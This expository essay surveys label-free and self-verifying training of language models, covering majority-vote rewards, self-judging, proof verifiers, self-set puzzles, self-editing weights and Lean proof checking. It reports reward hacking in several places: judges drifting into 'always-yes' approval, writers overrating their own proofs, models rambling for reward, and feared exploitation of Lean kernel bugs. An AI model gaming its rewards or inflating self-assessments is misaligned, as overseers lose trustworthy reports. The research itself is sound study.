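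Running code can also serve as the check, and it brings in a result from outside the model. A model that only predicts what a program would print is like Wittgenstein's example of someone who wants to justify the dimensions of a bridge by carrying out loading tests on the material in his imagination. If the model runs the program instead, its predictions can't alter the result. Suppose it has answered that there are 26 prime numbers below 100. It can write a program that tests each number for divisors, and the program will print 25, the correct count. But the model still determines what the program tests. If it treats 1 as a prime number, it may write the program to count 1 as well, and the program will print 26.

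## Training a machine on its own verdicts

When a model's check shares the mistake in its solution, such as counting 1 as a prime number, the user gets one wrong answer. Using that verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning does more harm, because it makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. The training also changes how the model judges, since the same model produces and checks the solutions. Developers are still interested in such training because correct answers are expensive to collect, and the hardest problems may have no known answers.

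### Rewards that need no answer key

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote several responses to each request, scored each one out of five, and was trained to prefer its highest-scoring response to its lowest-scoring one. The updated model then wrote and scored the next batch. Most of the requests were open-ended, so it was hard to tell whether the responses were getting better or only closer to what the model scored highly. Later experiments concentrated on mathematics, where researchers can withhold the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to check whether the model has improved.

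Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a model with rewards based on a vote among its own answers. The model answers each question many times. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 64 answers per question when it ran TTRL for comparison. The most common answer serves as the label, and answers that match it get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

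Even a wrong label can produce many correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 24, and eight attempts give 18, 18, 18, 24, 6, 9, 12 and 30. The vote picks 18, so three wrong answers earn a reward and the right one earns nothing. But the other four wrong answers correctly earn nothing, so half of the rewards are correct. *TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* calls this effect a "lucky hit", and Pan and colleagues use it to explain why the method can work on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

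*Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2025), does without a vote. Its method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being certain of each token it writes. If $p_t$ stands for the model's probabilities for the $t$-th token, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, the reward for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p)=\sum_{v} U(v)\log\frac{U(v)}{p(v)}.$$

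The second expression measures how far the probabilities are from an even spread. With a vocabulary of two words, it is 0 for a 50–50 split, 0.02 for 60–40 and 0.51 for 90–10. Because the method doesn't need to compare final answers, it also works for computer programs, which rarely match word for word.

*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGOR, a newer method that computes the gradient of the model's error on each response. The gradient lists how sensitive that error is to each of the model's weights. If its overall size, or norm, is small, this suggests that the response already fits the model well. VIGOR ranks eight responses by norm and gives them evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the smallest to −1 for the largest.

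The raw norm shrinks as responses get longer, from an average of about 180 at 250 tokens to about 90 at 1,000, so a model could increase its reward by rambling. Multiplying the norm by the square root of the response length removes nearly all of this difference. Without this correction, Wen and colleagues' smaller model did ramble, and it scored 0.08% on school arithmetic instead of 81.8%.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 mathematics problems with three kinds of reward and tested it on mathematics and programming. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

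| Reward | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 42.6 | 9.7 |
| Match with the right answer | 67.1 | 31.5 |
| Certainty (Intuitor) | 66.5 | 38.5 |
| Gradient norm (VIGOR) | 69.8 | 40.4 |

On these figures the model did as well without an answer key as with one. But before training it got only 43% on school arithmetic, while the smaller 3-billion-parameter model from the same family got 68%. The larger model could presumably do more arithmetic than its score suggested, and part of its gain probably came from learning to present its answers properly. Still, the gradient norm carries some information about correctness. Early in the smaller model's training, the response ranked best of eight by gradient norm was right 70.5% of the time, and the one ranked worst was right 52.7% of the time.

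### How the favoured answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that rewards of this kind all do the same thing, which they call sharpening: they concentrate probability on answers that the model already favours. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual training with a checker.) Their derivation starts from a standard training objective, which adds up the reward and subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the current model. The model that does best on this objective multiplies the probability of every rewarded answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales. If the majority answer has a share $p$ of the samples, its new share is

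$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of samples. On a second question, it gives the correct answer in 35% of samples, one particular wrong answer in 40%, and various other wrong answers in the remaining 25%. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of the most common answer to each question.

| Round | First question, right | Second question, right | Second question, favoured wrong answer | Average accuracy |
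|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 40% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 57% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 86% | 16% | 73% | 50.8% |
| 3 | 92% | 9% | 84% | 50.8% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

Training raises average accuracy from 47.5% to 50%, but the average hides a loss on the second question. Before training, 16 attempts at that question would have included the right answer 99.9% of the time, but afterwards no number of attempts would find it.

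He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update raises its share. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. The first condition holds when each vote uses enough samples. With only eight samples, an answer that the model gives 35% of the time will often beat one that it gives 40% of the time, so a chance result in an early vote could lead the model to settle on the less common answer to the second question.

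The example also shows why the gains run out. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method that takes a new majority vote as the model changes. According to the paper, this should help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer, a condition called a positive generation-verification gap. In the example, the vote starts with an advantage of 2.5 percentage points, since it would get the first question right and the second wrong. That advantage disappears once every sample agrees, because the vote is then the same as any single answer.

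To observe sharpening, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a small Qwen3 model on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for certainty. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was right, and only made the model surer of it. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

They then trained the model on six other problems, one at a time, where its most certain answers were mostly wrong. The model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Certainty training had already corrected both in the first experiment, so they were favourable test cases. Even so, training on one question evidently affects the answers to others, an effect the formula leaves out.

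### Gains that turn into losses

The effect across questions can be helpful or seriously harmful. A study by He and colleagues used majority voting to train the Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems, and compared this with training on the right answers. At first the two methods did about equally well on three competition tests, but then accuracy under majority voting fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers also varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

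The form of the collapse depends on the reward. One method rewards the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 99%, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of 37% and one of 500 tokens has 0.7%, so the model learned to write too little. Methods that reward low average uncertainty per token made models write too much, because a model can lower the average by repeating predictable phrases.

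Majority voting can also train a model to give a wrong answer after reasoning correctly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two responses from a model after 846 training steps. One question asked for a sugar solution of a certain strength, and the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar. The other asked for the top speed of a wheel, and the model reached the right formula. It then gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so the vote was unanimous and the reward was perfect. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes such failures to a shortcut in which training reinforces the tokens of the answer instead of the reasoning that leads to it.

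Sharpening alone does not explain this, because reinforcing the most likely answer to each question would not make the sugar problem end up at 0. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that this happens because all the questions share the same weights. In the paper's mathematical model, a small change that affects every question in the same way can grow alongside the separate preferences for each question, until every question gets the same answer. This becomes more likely as the number of questions increases. In a small language model, removing the shared direction of change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

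He and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of problems. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. In one run they chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model settled on the wrong answers but improved on two other tests.

Small sets also produced the best evidence that self-training can go beyond the original model's most common answers. He and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, without the answers. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 attempts at each problem was right 50.8% of the time. After training, single attempts were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only made the original majority answers more frequent, accuracy could not have passed 50.8%. However, the competition took place several months before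 the model's release, so the problems and their solutions may have been in its training text.

A user who wants the early gains without the collapse has to know when to stop training, and the reward can't be used to tell because it keeps rising. He and colleagues find that models that collapse later also gain more from training on right answers, so a short run could show which model is worth the expense. This test requires an answer key, although they describe it as needing no labels, because they define the collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the model's own rewards match the true ones.

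### A judge that learns to say yes

When the reward is the model's explicit verdict on its own work, training can raise the reward by making the model grade more leniently, which is easier than making its samples agree, as a vote requires.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this with instructions that contain several requirements, such as a request for three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". Another model had turned each request into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that the judge considered satisfied. A response that uses the word "travel" but meets the other two requirements should earn 2/3. The same weights write and judge the response, so the model can raise its reward to 1 either by removing the word or by overlooking it as a judge, and the reward doesn't favour the first over the second.

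When the model judged its own responses without safeguards, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can mark, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. By then the judge was approving almost everything, which the researchers call "always-yes collapse". In a separate run with an unchanging copy of the original model as the judge, the score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. A frozen judge with the same ability as the model therefore didn't improve the score, but the large drop occurred when the judge could change along with the model writing the responses.

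To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues had the model judge each checklist item several times. They also trained it as a judge, partly on items with known labels and partly on its own recent responses, where an item counted as satisfied if at least 75% of the model's verdicts were approvals and as failed if at most 37.5% were. They also penalised approvals within responses that had failed overall. With all these changes, the model scored 77.0% after 100 steps. With larger separate models as judges, it scored 82.4% or 84.0% after 200 steps and about 85% after 500. So even with some true labels, self-judgement achieved only a modest part of the gain available from an outside judge.

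He and colleagues had more success with a puzzle like the Game of 24, but with varying targets. The model judged its own expressions. Around training step 200 its verdicts became less accurate, as if it had begun to exploit the judge, but they then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. In a version of the model with better training in following instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The method probably worked better here because the prompt listed every step of the check, such as confirming that each number was used exactly once and calculating the result, which left the judge little room for leniency. With a differently worded prompt, the less trained version failed.

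### Training the judge on the vote

Pan and colleagues tried to make a vote and a judge correct each other. They call the problem with voting alone a "consensus trap": as training makes the answers agree, it also hides the cases where they agree on a false answer. In one TTRL run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of majority answers that were right stayed at about 70%.

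In this method, the model answers each question 32 times and then judges up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer. If at least half the verdicts are negative, the question drops out of that round. Otherwise, the model trains as a solver on the majority answer. It also trains as a judge, using the majority answer as an example of a correct solution and the rarest answer as an example of an incorrect one.

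The judge can learn to overrule the majority vote, even though the vote supplies its labels, because it is trained on the reasoning and on all the questions together. It can learn what sound algebra looks like from the questions the majority gets right, and then reject bad algebra on a question the majority gets wrong. This depends on the majority being right often enough to begin with.

The results fit this explanation. For a small Qwen3 model, the share of majority labels that were right rose from 75% to 88%. Its average accuracy on four tests was 38.7%, compared with 33.0% with TTRL. The method also beat TTRL by 5.9 percentage points on a Llama model and 4.7 on a larger Qwen model. The judge discarded only about 5% of right answers, but it still accepted just over 50% of wrong ones, down from about 78%.

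The balance between the two kinds of example was essential. When Pan and colleagues combined majority labels with an existing training method that lacked this balance, the judge rejected everything, the opposite extreme from Dash's. The model then kept revising correct answers, and its final accuracy dropped from about 45% to nearly zero. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses a simpler safeguard, which compares votes on a question with votes on a rephrased version of it. This kept accuracy stable on three Qwen models whose accuracy fell sharply under ordinary majority training.

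Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, let the judge select the label only when agreement is low, and skip the question if no answer passes. They found that the judge chose labels more accurately than the majority vote in these cases, by more than five percentage points at best, but added almost nothing when agreement was moderate or high. When agreement is high, their method uses the majority answer to train the judge, and gives a small bonus to solutions of unusual length to keep the model from settling into one way of solving problems.

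They also measured the loss of answers that the model could once find, which the two-question example predicts. The table shows averages over six tests for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Training | Right at one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| Vote and judge, by level of agreement | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Right answers | 45.6% | 70.2% |

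TTRL raised the score by 1.4 percentage points with one attempt but lowered it by 12 points with sixteen. The combined method avoided the loss and nearly matched training on correct answers. Li and colleagues report that, after a further phase of training aimed at single attempts, their model scored 50.5%, compared with 48.0% for the model trained on correct answers. That comparison covers only three of the six tests, and only their model had the extra phase.

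Their experiments also suggest a warning sign that developers could detect without an answer key. In a vote-trained model, response lengths became more uniform before the sixteen-attempt score began to fall. A developer could watch for this and stop training early, although uniform lengths might also mean that the model has found a reliable method.

### Buying a few right answers

If wrong majority labels cause the collapse, correcting some of them might prevent it. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first tested the cause by training models on majority labels, using an answer key to leave out every question where the majority was wrong. Training remained stable, so wrong labels were the main cause of the collapse.

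Wang and colleagues next asked which labels are worth paying for. Suppose five of a model's eight answers to a problem agree but are wrong. If the other three are right, rewarding agreement with the majority encourages the five wrong answers and discourages the three right ones. If the other three are wrong too, the true label would give every answer a reward of 0 and the model would learn nothing from it, so buying that label achieves less. The researchers measured the difference between the update produced by the majority label and the update produced by the true one. Calculating this difference requires the right answer, so they trained small classifiers on the labels already bought to predict it from the model's hidden states, the spread of its answers and their lengths.

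For each batch, the method obtains correct answers for 20% of the questions, keeps the majority labels that look most reliable, and discards the rest. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority vote for all | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
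| Right answers for a random 20%, vote for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Right answers for a selected 20%, the most reliable votes | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Right answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Supplying correct answers for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, because the model's wrong votes on the rest still harmed training. Models trained on that fifth alone did better than models that also used the votes. Supplying answers for the carefully chosen fifth gave most of the benefit of a full answer key, and nearly all of it for the largest model. This helps developers because they need fewer human labels, but the method still depends on those labels, and so do the classifiers that determine when to use the model's vote.

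### Improvement under random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported an experiment, *Spurious Rewards*, that makes nearly all of these gains harder to interpret. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that models from the same family also improved when the reward depended only on the answer's format, or even favoured wrong answers.

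A random reward contains no information about which answer is right, so the updates it produces should cancel out. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. The first concerns clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping affects some tokens more than others, so random updates may on balance strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to suit these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

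The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them from memory, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On problems the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation is that the starting model was strong. Some researchers favor it because they have seen gains outside the Qwen family and consider the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains. However, Shao's gains mostly did not appear in Llama and OLMo models, and they largely disappeared on problems from AIME 2025.

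The prompt matters too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The result differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Apparently the instruction can bring out a useful habit that some of the random updates then reinforce.

Improvement over the starting model is therefore weak evidence that the model's verdicts were accurate. If Shao's team had used a self-generated reward and seen a gain of 21 points, they might easily have credited the model with judging its own work. A convincing experiment would also train the same model on the same prompts with random rewards, and count only the gain beyond what those rewards produced. Comparisons between two self-generated rewards are less vulnerable to this problem, because both models would benefit from any improvement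 that training produces regardless of the reward. The advantage of Pan's method over TTRL is thus better evidence than either method's gain over the starting model, especially since it also appeared in a Llama model. Collapse is also informative, because a reward that reliably tracked correctness would not keep rising as accuracy fell.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

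### Sharpening and learning something new

Sharpening can raise a model's score on a single attempt, so a higher score does not show that the model has learned anything new. The same is true of a higher score over 16 attempts, although that is a harder test. If training raises the probability of a right answer from 1% to 10%, the chance of finding it in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 81%, even though the original model could already produce that answer.

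But sharpening can achieve more than the example of the two questions suggests. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in only 0.6% of attempts, and a majority vote on the final answer may well pick a wrong one. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the hard problem 60% of the time. The correct steps were already the model's most likely choices and have only become more likely, but a user would see a new ability. A similar effect could explain how training on 30 competition problems made a model more accurate than its own majority vote.

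A stricter test would use only problems that were written after the model's training text and that the original model fails to solve in thousands of attempts. An outside check would have to confirm that the trained model solved some of them, and a copy trained on random rewards would have to fail. The ten-step problem would not qualify, since a thousand attempts by the original model would almost certainly include a solution.

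Facts are a clearer case. Every reward described here would strengthen an error like the misprinted date of a battle, because the model gives that date consistently and with high confidence. He and colleagues conclude that self-generated rewards cannot keep improving a model beyond what it already knows. They expect more from rewards based on something outside the model's own probabilities, such as how well it predicts text it has not yet seen, or the result of running a program.

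## What humans still supply

Even when running a program settles whether an answer is right, somebody chose that test and decided how to use the result. The same is true of many systems whose makers call them self-verifying or self-improving. We can judge how much a system does alone by asking who supplied its specification, checking procedure and labels, and who decided whether to check or stop.

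### A model that grades its own proofs

An answer key is little use for marking proofs, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning and many problems don't ask for a number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model to find flaws in a proof without a reference solution, and then to make the model that writes proofs check its own work just as strictly.

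The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs using the team's marking scheme, which gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The team then trained a verifier to write a critique of a proof and end it with a score. The verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ was the mathematicians' score and $s'$ was the verifier's.

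The verifier could exploit this reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. The experts therefore also scored critiques on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the proof's score. The researchers used these critique scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its critique. On proofs held back from training, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier produced these ratings, part of the rise may only mean that the verifier had learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly.

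The next step was to train the proof writer, with the verifier's scores as its reward. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward, for responses in the required format, to

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's self-assessment. Suppose $m$ is 1. A correct proof that the writer recognises as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer admits that it is worthless and nothing if it claims success.

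As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts took longer to mark each proof. The researchers then ran the verifier many times on each new proof. Whenever a critique reported a flaw, the meta-verifier assessed that critique several times, and the critique stood if most assessments confirmed it. If enough critiques with the lowest score stood, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw was confirmed, the proof received a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and according to Shao and colleagues its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

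The procedure exploits the fact that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Its weakness is that if no critique reports the flaw in a proof, the proof enters the training data as an example of a correct one.

For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, judged each one 64 times, and used the criticisms to revise the best of them, all by itself. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 judgements. Mathematicians then marked the best proofs. The model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

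These results are good evidence that a model can learn to check its own proofs, because outside experts did the final marking. Some of the paper's other results are weaker evidence because the team's own verifier marked them. DeepSeekMath-V2 qualifies under the weak reading of the question, since nobody wrote down the steps for finding a flaw. People still wrote the marking scheme, provided the first labels and set the stopping rule.

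### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, went further and used no human-written training problems. In their system, one language model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. It might write a Python program that sorts a list and drops the first item, and choose the input 3, 1, 2. The Python interpreter runs the program and returns 2, 3. The model then has to predict that output from the program and the input. In other puzzles it has to find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples.

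The solver earns 1 for a right answer, and Python decides whether the answer is right. The reward for inventing a puzzle depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar r$ over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A puzzle that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, one that it gets right in two earns 0.75, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. The formula gives the highest reward to puzzles that the solver can only just solve, although the researchers describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

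Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, although they had practised only on code puzzles. Averaged across mathematics and programming, the system beat earlier models trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. Qwen models have also improved when trained with random rewards, so the gains over the starting models may overstate how much the models learned from the puzzles.

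People chose Python, the three kinds of puzzle and the reward formula for the experiment, and the starting model had learned from human text. The paper describes self-improvement "entirely without human intervention" as a future prospect. The system needs no labels because the correct output is, by definition, whatever Python returns. For the same reason, it can't learn from these puzzles whether a program does what its user wanted. If a sorting program has a bug, a solver that predicts the buggy output receives the full reward.

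### A learning rule that nobody wrote

In both of these systems, people also wrote the rule by which the model learns from its rewards, but a machine can discover such a rule too. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* a neural network that replaces rules such as temporal-difference learning, where a programmer specifies the target each estimate should move towards. Their network receives an agent's predictions, actions and rewards and produces the targets. Some of the agent's predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the network also determines what the agent learns to predict.

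The researchers trained the network by having many agents learn from its targets and adjusting it so that the agents would collect more reward. The resulting rule did better than the best human-designed rules on 57 Atari games. It also beat several leading methods on games that were not used to discover it.

This partly answers the old complaint that engineers decide what a learning system should predict. But the reward is an input to the rule and also determines which rules are good, and humans still supplied it, because each game's makers defined its score.

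### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a language model alter itself more directly. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model its graded answers to practice math problems and a programming session in which it could read and change its own weights. The model could also compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The researchers blocked all ordinary training, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning.

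The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems the model had not seen. It increased one setting equally in many layers, and fewer answers then ran past the length limit. In another session with a shorter limit, the model had failed to finish about 80% of its practice answers, but 96% of those it finished were right. The gain may therefore come more from finishing more answers than from better reasoning.

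People and the model both influenced which edits were kept. Every answer was graded against a reference answer. In the first version of the experiment, the model tested its edits on practice problems of its choice and decided alone whether to submit one. In the second version, which produced the 6.6-point gain, the researchers' software also tested the final edit once on reserved problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model then submitted the edit or withdrew it. Over the first eight sessions, it withdrew five edits and submitted three, two of which brought clear improvements. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, although the paper's summary describes each edit as improving on the last.

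The choice of test matters a great deal. A smaller model from the same family, with 9 billion parameters, tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

The 27-billion-parameter model's tests had limits too. In a second task, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy of the model with random numbers and told the model only that some values were corrupt. The model found the damaged block of weights and trimmed the extreme values there and in 19 other blocks. This raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Trimming only the damaged block would have raised it to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. The model's tests had correctly shown that the repair as a whole improved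 the copy.

### A proof and its checker, both by Claude

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no reference answer, but Lean's checkers could test every step without one. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks on the day of the proof's release. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

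A machine also wrote one of the checkers that certified the solution. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote this checker, con-leche, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that con-leche is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true of certain objects in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the proof assumes that set theory is consistent.

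According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the project seemed urgent because AI models had become very good that year at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on proofs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

Claude wrote con-leche, a program that helped certify a proof Claude had found. The official kernel, which people built, checked the proof that con-leche is consistent and also checked the Riemann proof directly. Without these checks, the evidence would depend on Claude's judgement and be weak, since the program and the proof might share a mistake. According to the Lean community blog, the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not affect them.

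### Why someone must read the statement

None of these programs can establish that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that formulated it, well before Claude found the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

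$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\neq -2(n+1)\ \text{for every natural number } n \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12 .$$

The zeta function $\zeta$ is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis concerns only its other zeros. The formula excludes exactly these zeros because natural numbers in Lean start at 0. If they started at 1, the formula would not exclude −2, and the statement would be false.

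Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, shows the same convention causing an error. If someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and every $n\geq 3$, Lean accepts it as a statement, but it is false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

An error of this kind does little damage, because nobody will be able to prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is worse. If the author also added the condition $n<3$ by mistake, no number would meet both conditions, so the theorem would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

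A proof may also establish less than the paper it accompanies claims. Among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the code could easily assume it did.

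Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. When the Xena post was written, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This counts as evidence because a mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it relies on a machine's proof to check a statement that a machine also wrote, when people were supposed to supply the statement.

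### When the human answer is wrong

People may state a problem correctly and still get the answer wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and its own programs, gave the right final answer to 49. At first the researchers thought it had got several more wrong. When they consulted the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

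Faulty answer keys are a wider problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test, on which graders had rejected a model's answers. It traced 86 of the rejections to errors in the test, four to errors in grading and eight to errors by the model. Reinforcement learning with such a key would train a model to give up correct answers.

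Astra's answers exposed the experts' errors, but the experts settled who was right by rechecking their own calculations. They had reason to recheck only where Astra's answer differed from theirs, so any mistake Astra shared with an expert would have gone unnoticed.

People also had to supply the questions. An automated analysis found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and the researchers then accepted answers under each convention the agents had used. Chandra and colleagues report from experience, without measurements, that agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems and, when asked for new ones, dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting.

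### Who supplied what

The table sets out the human and machine contributions to five of these cases.

| Case | Specification | Checking procedure | Labels | When to check or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Researchers' marking scheme | Learned by the model | Experts at first, later models | Researchers' rule |
| Absolute Zero | The model's puzzles, as Python executes them | Python | None from people | Researchers' rule |
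| Machine-discovered learning rule | Scores of existing games | The games | None | Researchers' training schedule |
| Self-rewriting model | More right answers on set problems | Comparison with reference answers | Reference answers | The model, plus one compulsory test |
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathlib's statement, which experts vetted | Lean's kernel and other checkers, one written by Claude | None | Mathematicians |

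Labels are evidently the easiest human contribution to remove. Three of the five cases needed no human labels, because a program, a game or a logical system determined the outcome. Machines have also taken over some of the checking procedures. The specification has been the hardest to hand over. Absolute Zero comes closest to doing so, since its model writes each puzzle, but people still decided that agreement with Python would count as success.

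### Evaluators that nobody designed

Five cases can't show that people must always supply the standard. An argument from nature suggests that they need not:

1. Animals and people check their solutions to problems.
2. Nobody designed the faculties with which they check.
3. Therefore a verifier can exist without a designer.

A song thrush, for example, beats a snail against a stone until the shell breaks, then stops and eats. No one gave it the problem, the solution or the way to detect success. The second premise is less certain for people, who learn many of their checks from teachers. But they don't learn all of them that way, since a child can tell without being taught that a tower of blocks has fallen.

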